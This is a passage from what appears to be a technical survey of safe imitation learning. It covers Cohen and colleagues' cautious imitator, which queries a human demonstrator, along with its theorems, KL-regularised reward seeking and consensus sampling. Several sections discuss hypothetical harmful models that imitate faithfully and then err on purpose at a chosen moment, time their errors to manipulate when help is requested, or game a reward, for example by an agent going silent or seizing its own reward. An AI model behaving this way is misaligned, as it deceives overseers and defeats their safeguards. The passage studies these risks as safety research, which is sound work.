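They also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The demonstrator had access to a target speed that varied from run to run. On HalfCheetah, the imitator received only whether its speed was above or below the target, and on Ant it did not receive the target until step 200. They compared cloning with DAgger, using either the current state or the last five steps as input for each.

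The longer history made cloning worse on average, and the clones tended to repeat their previous actions. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier driving studies that found the same habit in steering, braking and acceleration. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply with the longer history, and DAgger eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better. Both methods shared 25 recordings, but DAgger also received 180 extra runs on HalfCheetah and 225 on Ant, so its lead over cloning is weaker evidence for the theory than the opposite effects of history on the two methods. The comparison of history lengths used only four training runs per method and a history of five steps, much shorter than the full histories in the theorems.

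## An imitator that acts only where plausible models agree

A Bayesian learner that acts on its mixture from the start behaves like a single model drawn at random from its prior. Cohen and colleagues avoid this with a cautious imitator, which acts on its own only as far as the plausible models of the demonstrator agree and leaves the rest to the demonstrator. It learns in a single run without restarts, and the theorems about it assume almost nothing about the environment.

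### How the imitator chooses

The imitator ranks its models by posterior weight, which it updates only on the demonstrator's actions. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models, where α is a small number fixed in advance. The top set therefore includes every model with a posterior weight of at least α, and has at most 1/α members.

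The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who acts in its place for that step.

Suppose the top set contains two models of the driver, which turn right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. The van turns right on its own with probability 0.6, left with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. These are the same three probabilities as in the coupling of the two vehicles at the crossroads. With two models, θ always equals the TV distance between the models' predictions.

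If the first model is correct, the driver turns right on 70% of the queries, so the van turns right with probability 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.67 overall. The van would match the driver's 70% if the driver turned right on every query, but the driver doesn't know which turns the imitator has underrepresented and drives as usual.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Queries add θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the overall probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator never takes therefore has probability 0. The per-step gap is at most θ(1−θ), which is never more than 0.25.

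### One decision in the restaurant example

The travel agent's three clients write at random times. When nobody writes, every model predicts that the agent does nothing, so the imitator does not need to ask. On the first request, all 531,441 models are in the top set, and a restaurant with all four features is the only recommendation to which they all give positive probability. The imitator recommends this with probability 1/81 and otherwise asks the agent. If it sampled from the ordinary mixture instead, it would leave out the Michelin star with probability 1/3, even for a client who always demands one.

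Cohen and colleagues work through a later decision, at step 1,000 of a run with α = 10⁻¹⁴. The second client always wants a Michelin star and an Instagrammable restaurant, wants many vegetarian options with probability 2/3, and wants unfamiliar local specialities with probability 1/3. By step 1,000 the imitator had seen the agent answer 44 of this client's requests, and nearly all the posterior weight was on the correct probabilities. The top set still contained several rival models. One, in which the client wants local specialities with probability 2/3, was about four million times less probable than the true model, but it stayed in the set because α is far smaller than one in four million.

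The table shows the four recommendations that the true model allows. All of them include the star and the Instagrammable setting.

| Vegetarian options | Local specialities | Agent | Imitator on its own | Imitator including queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.214 |
| yes | no | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.391 |
| no | yes | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.144 |
| no | no | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.251 |
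| Total | | 1 | 0.370 | 1 |

For the recommendation with neither optional feature, the models in the top set give probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9, so the imitator uses 1/9. The four minimums add up to 10/27, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability, 17/27, or 0.63. It still asks about most requests, but its overall choices are only 0.06 from the agent's in TV.

A larger α would reduce queries but weaken the protection. With the same posterior and α = 10⁻⁷, the query probability for this request would be 0.44, but the upper bound on the probability that the true model ever leaves the top set would rise from about 5 in a billion to 5%.

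Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, with a spread of about 53. At Cohen and colleagues' request rates, roughly 12,000 of the steps in each run involve a client, so the agent handled about one request in 25. In this example, a client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. No client quit in any run, but 60 client histories without a loss are still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 5%. The list of models also included an exactly correct model, which would rarely happen with a real travel agent.

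### The five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. The bounds share one constant:

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Theorems 3 to 5 concern runs in which the true model never leaves the top set, and Theorem 2 bounds the probability of all other runs. In Theorem 5, P is the probability of a bad event within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, and p is the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set.

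| Theorem | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expected sum of θ³ over the endless run | s |
| 2 | probability that the true model ever leaves the top set | α/w |
| 3 | expected sum of cubed action errors | s/(1−α/w) |
| 4 | KL divergence from the imitator's first t steps to the demonstrator's | s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1−α/w)² − ln(1−α/w) |
| 5 | p | largest p with p × exp(−(st²/p)^(1/3)) ≤ P |

Theorem 1 implies that the query probability θ tends to 0, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

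The action error in Theorem 3 is the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the demonstrator's probability of choosing the action and the probability that the imitator itself chooses it. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's probability is never higher than the demonstrator's, and the differences sum to θ. Theorem 3 therefore follows directly from the first two theorems.

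Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence in the direction that would be infinite if the imitator could do something the demonstrator never does. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step tends to 0. Theorem 5 bounds p for single events. For very small P, the bound is roughly st²/(ln(1/P))³, which tends to 0 as P does, but far more slowly. Neither theorem requires a limit on how bad an event can be, whereas earlier work on imitation assumed that losses were bounded.

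Theorems 4 and 5 also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. This condition fails if a client leaves on learning that a program picked the restaurant, or if an agent's judgement worsens because the imitator rarely consults them.

### Why the true model stays in the top set

The proof of Theorem 2 tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at each crossroads to choose between left and right, and the only rival model says the driver always turns right. If the two models start with equal weights, the inverse is 2. A left turn eliminates the rival and lowers the inverse to 1, while a right turn reduces the true model's weight to 1/3 and raises the inverse to 3. The two turns are equally likely, so the expected inverse is still 2.

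Each action the demonstrator takes multiplies the inverse by the mixture's probability for that action divided by the demonstrator's. Averaged over the demonstrator's actions, this factor is the sum of the mixture's probabilities for every action the demonstrator might take, which is at most 1. The inverse is therefore a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value never exceeds its current value. It doesn't change when the imitator acts on its own, because the imitator learns only from queries.

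Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the inverse of the true model's weight to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock's price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, sell after that rise and expect a profit. Likewise, if the inverse weight starts at 1/w, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough to keep the model in the top set.

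Bengio and colleagues also show that this bound on the posterior can be nearly exact. Suppose the true model has a small prior weight and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 1, and the two agree from then on. If the observation occurs, the true model's weight falls to about 5% of its prior value, and no later observation can restore it.

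They themselves use the top set to predict harm from a proposed action, so they take the highest probability of harm across the set instead of the lowest probability of an action. They tested this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if the payout is too high, with 1,024 models of its payouts. Over 10,000 episodes of random play, the highest prediction was at least as large as the true probability of harm more often than the theorem requires, and much more often when α was large. But with large α, the prediction was usually too low for actions with a 50% risk of explosion. With α close to 0, the system rejected almost every action, so it avoided explosions but earned little.

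### From prediction errors to queries

Theorem 1 needs every model in the top set to predict well, including those with tiny weights. Cohen and colleagues prove this in four steps:

1. Average the n highest-ranked models according to their posterior weights. For a learner that sees every step, the total expected squared error of this average is at most 6/w + 3 for any n. The proof extends Poland and Hutter's analysis of the single best model, which is the case n = 1.
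2. The n-th model is the difference between two such averages, one with it and one without it. If the model makes up only a share α of the total, small errors in the averages can hide an error up to about 1/α times as large in the model. Squared errors therefore gain a factor of 1/α².
3. The top set has at most 1/α models. Adding up their squared errors contributes another factor of 1/α, for a total of (24/w + 12)/α³.
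4. The query probability is the sum of the shortfalls over all actions, so its square is at most |A| times the sum of their squares. But the imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it asks, which has probability θ. The bound therefore applies to θ × θ², which explains the cube.

The fourth step reflects a drawback of learning only from queries. As the imitator becomes more confident, it queries less often and has fewer chances to detect the remaining disagreements.

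### From queries to whole runs

At each step, the KL divergence between the imitator's overall choice and the demonstrator's is at most ln(1+θ), which is no more than θ. To bound the divergence over a whole run, Cohen and colleagues therefore need a limit on the sum of θ, but Theorem 1 limits only the sum of θ³. Hölder's inequality, a general limit on sums of products, connects the two:

sum of θ over t steps ≤ t^(2/3) × (sum of θ³)^(1/3).

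If the cubes of the query probabilities add up to 1,000 over a million steps, the probabilities themselves add up to at most 1,000^(1/3) × 1,000,000^(2/3) = 100,000. A constant θ of 0.1 reaches this limit exactly, so a bound on the cubes alone cannot give an exponent lower than 2/3 on the number of steps.

A finite sum of cubed asking probabilities does not guarantee that the trajectory gap stays below 1. Suppose the driver turns right with probability 0.7 at every crossroads, and the only rival model, which has equal prior weight, assigns probability 0.7 − 1/(3√t) to a right turn at crossroads t. While both models are in the top set, the van asks with probability θ = 1/(3√t) and turns right with overall probability 0.7 − 0.1/√t. The cubes of θ sum to only about 0.1. But if the gap of 0.1/√t persists forever, the two distributions over infinite runs are completely distinguishable by Kakutani's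 criterion.

Further learning does not solve the problem. The van asks less and less often, and each answer provides less evidence because the two models' predictions converge. Over the infinite run, the answers shift the log odds towards the true model by only about 0.2 on average. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the probability that the van ever drops the rival is below 0.001, so the trajectory gap eventually exceeds 0.999. But the gap grows very slowly, and the long-run share of right turns is still 0.7.

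Theorem 5 uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. Each step multiplies the ratio of a run's probability under the imitator to its probability under the demonstrator by at most 1 + θ. Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, so a rare bad event may consist of exactly the runs in which the imitator queries unusually often. If the event has probability p, the expected sum of cubes given the event can be as large as s/p. This is why p appears inside the exponential and why the limit on p falls so slowly as P shrinks.

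### How large the bounds are

In the restaurant example there are 17 actions, counting doing nothing, so with α = 10⁻¹⁴ the limit in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of θ³ can never exceed the number of steps, so the limit constrains the sum only in runs longer than about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. This run had 32,768. The ordinary Bayesian bound on the mixture's total KL divergence is 13.2 for the same list of models, but it applies to a learner that only watches.

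Choosing another α helps less than one might hope. The table compares settings in which all models have equal prior weight.

| Example | α | Limit on losing the true model | Limit on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, 531,441 models | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Restaurant, 531,441 models | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Two models, two actions | 0.025 | 0.05 | 7.7 million |

In the simplest case with two models, one describes a driver who always turns left and the other a driver who always turns right. The imitator asks once and eliminates the wrong model, so it never asks again and the true sum is 1.

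Theorem 5 is even less informative here. Its limit drops below 1 only if P is below exp(−s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)), which is about exp(−6 × 10¹⁶) for a single step and exp(−6 × 10¹⁹) for 32,768 steps. In the restaurant example, every complete run the agent and clients could produce has a probability above exp(−300,000). The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for any event that is possible when the agent acts throughout.

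Large constants are only part of the reason. Suppose the query probabilities in a run add up to 487, the average number of queries in the experiment. The product of the factors 1 + θ is then at least 2^487, or about 10¹⁴⁶. Even if we knew exactly how often the imitator queries, this argument could rule out a large increase in probability only for events that were already extremely rare.

For short runs, a simpler bound is more useful. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the relative probability of a run, so p ≤ 2^t × P. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an event over ten steps, this limits p to about 0.1%. Theorem 5 improves on the doubling bound only after about 3s steps.

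The guarantee is strong for events that are impossible under the demonstrator. If the agent never sends the second client to a restaurant without a Michelin star, the imitator can do so only after the true model has left the top set. The probability that this ever happens, from the first request through an endless run, is at most 5 in a billion. This bound needs only Theorem 2 and the rule of taking minimums, so it does not depend on the enormous constant s.

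The other theorems show that, in principle, an imitator with the right model on its list can learn during a single run, ask the demonstrator for help less and less often, and approach the demonstrator's choices. This holds even if the demonstrator is random and responds to the entire history. Cohen and colleagues describe their results as the first formal guarantees for imitation in environments that don't restart.

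They leave open whether the dependence on 1/α³ is necessary, and say they found only a roundabout proof. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, and doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies it by about 16. They suggest that an initial period in which the demonstrator makes every decision could raise the true model's weight before the imitator starts to act. The weight rises quickly if many models make clearly wrong predictions early on, but slowly if each wrong model differs from the truth at only one step.

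Choosing α also requires estimating w, and they offer no general method for doing so. Their theorems assume exact realizability, and they leave to future work whether a list containing only a close approximation of the demonstrator would be enough.

### A limit for agents that seek reward

The same minimum rule could restrain an agent that pursues reward instead of imitating. Developers often train language models to earn reward while limiting their KL divergence from a base policy, a model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an ordinary Bayesian imitator makes a poor base policy.

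Suppose the driver would never mount the pavement, but the mixture gives this a probability of 0.001 in an unfamiliar street because the evidence so far does not rule it out. A policy that always mounts the pavement there has a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, from the mixture. With a KL budget of 7 for the whole run, the agent can do this once if it earns more reward. The policy's KL divergence from the real driver would be infinite.

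With the cautious imitator as the base, the action has probability 0 as long as the true model is in the top set, so no finite budget allows it. More generally, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability. A policy's KL divergence from the minimums is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any budget that limits the divergence from the minimums also limits the divergence from the demonstrator. Since the minimums may add up to much less than 1, there may be no complete policy within the budget, and the agent must then be able to decline to act or ask for help.

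An experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues illustrates the weakness of an ordinary base policy. They used the language model Mixtral to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it more when the student's replies had a more positive tone. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since after a few silences the base model assigned further silence a higher probability. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations better 89% of the time.

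Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner, and the experiment did not test the cautious alternative. The researchers know of no practical way to approximate that alternative. A group of separately trained models might substitute for the top set, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues review, learners asked for help when such a group disagreed or when they predicted that their own error would be large, but always in environments that restart.

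### Asking for help without a prior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior with an assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. The learner can ask a mentor what to do and gets no other feedback. The mentor follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each situation. If the learner uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another, the added risk of catastrophe is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

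The learner's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps, so a low average risk per step is not enough. Plaut and colleagues require the difference between the mentor's and the learner's probabilities of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps to tend to 0 as T grows, while the fraction of steps on which the learner queries the mentor also tends to 0.

This is provably impossible in general. For any learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. It is possible if the mentor's rule comes from a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner in ordinary online prediction. Every finite list of rules meets this condition, but some simple infinite classes, such as rules of the form "turn right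 if the reading is above some threshold", have an infinite dimension. For many of these, including thresholds, the guarantee still holds if the situations are random enough not to concentrate too heavily in any small region.

The learner must know the class of possible rules but does not have to assign them prior weights. However, the theory does not cover the random, history-dependent demonstrators that Cohen and colleagues allow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn reward in environments where some actions cannot be undone. Its algorithm mostly follows a method designed for settings without catastrophes and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions from online learning, its average regret per step and query rate both tend to 0, without restarts.

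## How much rests on the prior

The guarantees for the cautious imitator depend on w, the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Michael Cohen announced the method in February 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. That problem is the risk that a learning process settles on a model with its own goals, which predicts well during testing and then errs on purpose when doing so would serve them. Cohen's solution was to have the imitator ask for help whenever plausible models disagree. Much of the later discussion was about how often it would have to ask.

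### The cost in queries

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the number of queries could be impossibly large even if the demonstrator is deterministic. Applied to the delivery van, the argument runs:

1. The van's program has N equally plausible models of the driver. One is correct and the others are harmful.
2. The van will pass N dangerous junctions, and at each one a different model disagrees with all the rest.
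3. At N − 1 of these junctions, the lone dissenter is a harmful model, and the rest predict the driver's action correctly. At the remaining junction, the dissenter is the correct model, and all the harmful ones predict the same catastrophic action.
4. Nothing in the earlier data shows which junction that is.
5. The van therefore has to ask wherever a model dissents, so the number of queries grows in proportion to N, which is 1/w.
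6. For a realistic model of a person, w is probably below 2^(−10^14), so nobody could answer that many queries.

Cohen accepted the conclusion for this case, but pointed out that the answers eliminate some models. If N is 1,000 and the fatal junction comes at a random position, the van asks about 500 times on average. The ordinary posterior mixture never asks, and its total KL divergence still stays within the lifetime limit of ln 1,000, or 6.9. But if the fatal junction comes first, the mixture gives the correct action probability 1/1,000 and uses up the whole limit on a single catastrophic error.

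Cohen's main reply was that real models would rarely be so evenly matched. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would probably have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates a constant share of the wrong models, the number of observations needed grows with ln(1/w) instead of 1/w. With Christiano's figure for w, that still requires 10^14 halvings, although one long observation can produce many of them.

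Christiano agreed that the cost would be logarithmic for a while. But if any harmful models exist, this phase must end, because eventually the only competing models left are ones that predict well and err on purpose. The theorem does not cover a cost that depends on how soon this happens. Cohen conceded that the claim about early elimination might be hard to formalise as anything more than an extra assumption.

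They also disagreed about whether harmful models would spread out their errors. An error triggers a query, which eliminates the model that made it. Cohen argued that wearing out the human's patience would benefit only the remaining harmful models, so no model would gain by erring first. Many might instead choose the same especially valuable moment, and one query would then stop them all. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when the van was likely to ask. Cohen answered that the van decides whether to ask only after the models have made their predictions. This order prevents the error as long as the true model is in the top set, but it does not limit the number of queries.

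### Voting, and the weight of harmful models

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched a scheme in which the number of times the van asks depends mainly on a ratio of prior weights. Suppose there are two possible actions and every model is deterministic. Let h be an upper limit on the combined prior weight of the harmful models. The scheme discards every model with less prior weight than the true one. At each step, the van adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action. It acts if those models all agree or if one total exceeds the other by more than h, and otherwise it asks.

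A lead of more than h means that the harmless models alone would have chosen the same action. When the van does ask, the vote is close, so the answer eliminates roughly half of the surviving weight. This continues until the surviving weight is close to h. After that, a query may eliminate only one model, but every model has a weight of at least w. The total number of queries is therefore of order

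ln(1/h) + h/w.

If h is 0.001 and w is one in a million, the first stage takes about 10 queries and the second on the order of 1,000. If h/w is 2^100, the second stage takes about 10^30 queries.

Christiano agreed that this settled the query count for deterministic demonstrators, and expected something like (h/w)² for random ones, since harmful models could then shift probabilities slightly. The scheme requires known limits on h and w, and it assumes that a vote among harmless models is always safe. Kosoy noted elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless model.

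The remaining dispute was over the size of h/w. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Under a prior that favours short programs, each additional bit halves a model's weight. If an accurate model of a person takes a trillion bits, a harmful model that is 100 bits (one part in ten billion) shorter has 2^100 times its weight.

Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a harmful one, because a harmful model must predict the person correctly and also decide when to stop doing so. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it generates that subroutine from a compressed description. Cohen also observed that a single harmful model requires only one query, however large its weight. Christiano answered that if one harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be about 2^100 harmful models no longer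 than the true one, since one can pad the short program with arbitrary bits.

In a 2016 essay, Christiano described how a short program might turn out to be harmful. The program could simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and deliberately output an imitation of human data. If someone relied on the program's predictions, the beings could influence our world with a well-timed error. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that the beings would have to pick out our world, and the place in it where the data come from, among all the worlds worth influencing. This takes as many bits for them as for any other program. A program that samples directly from the same range of worlds could leave out the beings, so it should be shorter.

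This argument about program lengths is plausible but not a proof. Abram Demski argues in his May 2021 essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that nobody knows how to show that harmful models must be more complex than harmless ones. Adding a short piece of code might turn any harmless model into a harmful one.

### When the true model is missing

The cautious imitator is safe only if α, the threshold for its top set, is smaller than w. Koen Holtman illustrated this in the Alignment Forum discussion with ten billion equally weighted models and α = 1/10,000. The top set then contains 10,000 models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If all the harmful models are set to kill the demonstrator at the same moment, the imitator does so without querying the demonstrator first. Its later queries get no response, so it learns that the demonstrator's policy is to do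 nothing. Setting α below one in ten billion prevents this, but the imitator then has to consult all ten billion models.

Cohen considered realizability less of a problem for imitation than for learners that must model a world containing themselves, because an imitator can be larger than the person it copies. Demski objected that the list of candidate models would still be far too long to use. Even 100 neurons with ten possible settings each give 10^100 combinations.

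It is unsafe to replace the true model with a close approximation. Suppose the driver turns right with probability 0.7, the best harmless model predicts 0.6, and a harmful model predicts 0.7 until the day it errs. If the two models start with equal weights, each observed turn multiplies the harmful model's relative weight by about 1.02 on average. After about 1,500 observed turns, the harmless model drops out of the top set even with α = 10⁻¹⁴, and nothing in the set then counteracts the harmful model.

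Running many models also takes a lot of computation. Demski suggested that if one training run in ten produces a safe system, about ten runs would give a high chance of including one. If the runs are independent, ten give a 65% chance and 44 give a 99% chance. But the runs are unlikely to be independent. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", argued that neural network training finds whichever good model is easiest to reach, and that repeated runs tend to produce models with similar errors. Kosoy hoped that random starting points or an evolving population of networks could provide enough variety. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian learners.

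Demski's most serious objection was that harmful models can determine when the imitator asks for help. A self-driving car might, for example, hand over control in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. A deterministic model can cause this only once, because the answer it triggers rules it out, but a stochastic model may survive. No fixed training period removes the danger, because a wrong program can match the right one until it finishes a long calculation, and no computable formula limits how long a program of a given length can run before it finishes.

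*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the assumption that one model is exactly right with the assumption that at least s of k models are safe. The algorithm draws a complete answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. It abstains after R rejections. The probability that it outputs a harmful answer is at most R times the average probability of a harmful answer under the s safest models.

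With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the cautious imitator's minimum rule applied to whole answers. The algorithm often abstains when answers are long, because it needs the models' distributions to overlap. With two models that turn right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, it would answer 90% of the time for one crossroads, 29% for a route of 100 crossroads, and about 0.1% for a route of 1,000. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

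They tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, the algorithm never returned such an image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and assigned almost no probability to the images with hidden numbers.

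### Seeking reward near an imitator

Developers often penalise a reward-seeking system's KL divergence from an imitator. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is meant to stop the system from exploiting errors in the reward. The earlier pavement example showed that an agent can exploit an action that an ordinary Bayesian imitator has not ruled out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the direction of the KL divergence.

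Training makes the driver's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty limits the agent's divergence from the imitator, but neither limits how far the agent is from the driver. In the pavement example, the driver's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001.

The paper's main theorem shows that the problem persists however much data the imitator has. It assumes that the imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all computable models, with more weight on shorter programs. The reasoning can be illustrated with snow:

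1. Choose an event that is simple to describe and has never happened before, such as the van's first snowfall.
2. Each model of the driver has a variant that behaves identically until it snows and then pursues nearly the maximum reward. Suppose this change adds 30 bits to the program.
3. No data from before the snow can distinguish a model from its variant. The variants therefore keep at least 2^(−30) of the total weight, or about a billionth.
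4. Once it snows, an agent can follow the variants' policy for the rest of its life at a total KL cost of at most 30 bits, or 21 in the natural-log units used so far.

In the theorem, the added length is the sum of the complexities of the reward function, the event and a number that sets the target reward, plus a small constant. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened yet, as simpler events occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

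The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that an agent will find it. A KL budget smaller than the added length could rule the policy out. The policy is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider that plausible for a very capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

A limit on total variation would be worse than a KL limit, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the driver. Under a total variation (TV) limit, the agent would gain the most reward by shifting probability to the highest-reward actions, including ones the driver never takes. With a TV limit of 0.05, it could drive onto the pavement on nearly 5% of trips. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the driver would rule this out, because the driver never does it.

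Using the cautious imitator as the reference repairs the KL limit, but a human may have to remain available indefinitely for the steps on which the agent declines to act. The repair also still requires an α smaller than w, which means running many models. Cohen and colleagues add that keeping an agent close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass humans, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

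Their experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent, used Mixtral, which is now several generations old. The experiment's most useful lesson is that a small KL divergence per token can allow a complete change in behaviour. A total KL budget of 10 allowed behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and the agent used almost all of the budget to become mostly silent. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent replies, even though the KL divergence per token was lower.

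Training practice has since become more varied. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it is better to correct a faulty reward, because the penalty only limits the damage. In a related experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the KL penalty greatly improved the policy when the learned reward was an ordinary one, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to give cautious estimates.

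### Whether advanced imitators would be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator should be hard to distinguish from a human, which it would not be if it gained total control and allowed extinction.

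Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, including Christiano's about simulated beings. David Krueger suggests that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of the data than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator might learn to pursue goals by any means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all the data, and no human has pursued a goal by first taking over the world. A third counterargument, from a story by Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might come to predict its own actions as those of a fictional superintelligence. They reply that it would then write what a human author would write, and no human author can supply a plan that works.

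Their argument is weakest where it moves from good imitation in general to good imitation at every critical moment. A harmful model could be indistinguishable from a human in every test and err only once, as in Christiano's junctions example. Hubinger and co-authors described a similar possibility in 2019, in which a goal-directed part of a neural network behaves well during training so that it can act differently later.

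Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation training would produce a goal-directed part. First, it would need to represent a world that continues after the current computation, even though doing so would not improve its predictions. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so further training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They acknowledge that this second argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. Both arguments are reasons to expect h/w to be small, but neither gives a value for it.

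Also, nobody in the recordings has total control over humanity, so the recordings cannot show what a person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter's argument partly avoids this problem, because the imitator would first have to gain that control, which no human has done.

They limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward to be a serious extinction risk, and recommend that regulators treat such agents differently from imitators. Their argument therefore doesn't cover language models that developers train first on human text and then to earn reward.

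## Guarantees when the reward is inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue, then plans a policy to maximize it. A reward can guide the van even on a street that no recording covers, as long as the learner can predict where each turn leads. Unlike cloning, the methods below therefore need a model or simulator of the environment.

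### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a customer lives to the right of a crossroads and the driver always turns right. A reward of 1 for reaching the customer would explain this, but so would a reward of 1 for turning right. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then equally good.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards make a given policy optimal when there are finitely many states. Their condition, as given in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy must not lead to a better future. Each such comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards. Doubling a reward that satisfies all the inequalities, or adding two such rewards, gives another that satisfies them.

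Some changes to the reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, each place in town could be assigned a number, and the van could receive an extra reward on each move equal to γ times the number of the place it enters minus the number of the place it leaves. Over an infinite discounted run, these extra rewards add up to minus the number of the starting place, which no policy can change. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ambiguity in the reward remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

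### Matching feature totals

The ambiguity is harmless if the van only has to do as well as the driver in the same town. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved this for rewards that are weighted sums of k known features. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. For example, a feature could be 1 if the van is tailgating and 0 otherwise. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

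A policy's feature total is the expected discounted sum of a feature over the run. The policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so for every permitted set of weights

regret ≤ the largest gap between the two policies in any feature total.

With γ = 0.99, suppose the driver's totals are 2 for tailgating and 60 for driving in the right lane, and the van's are 3 and 59.5. If these are the only features, regret is at most 1 out of a possible 100, whatever the driver's true weights.

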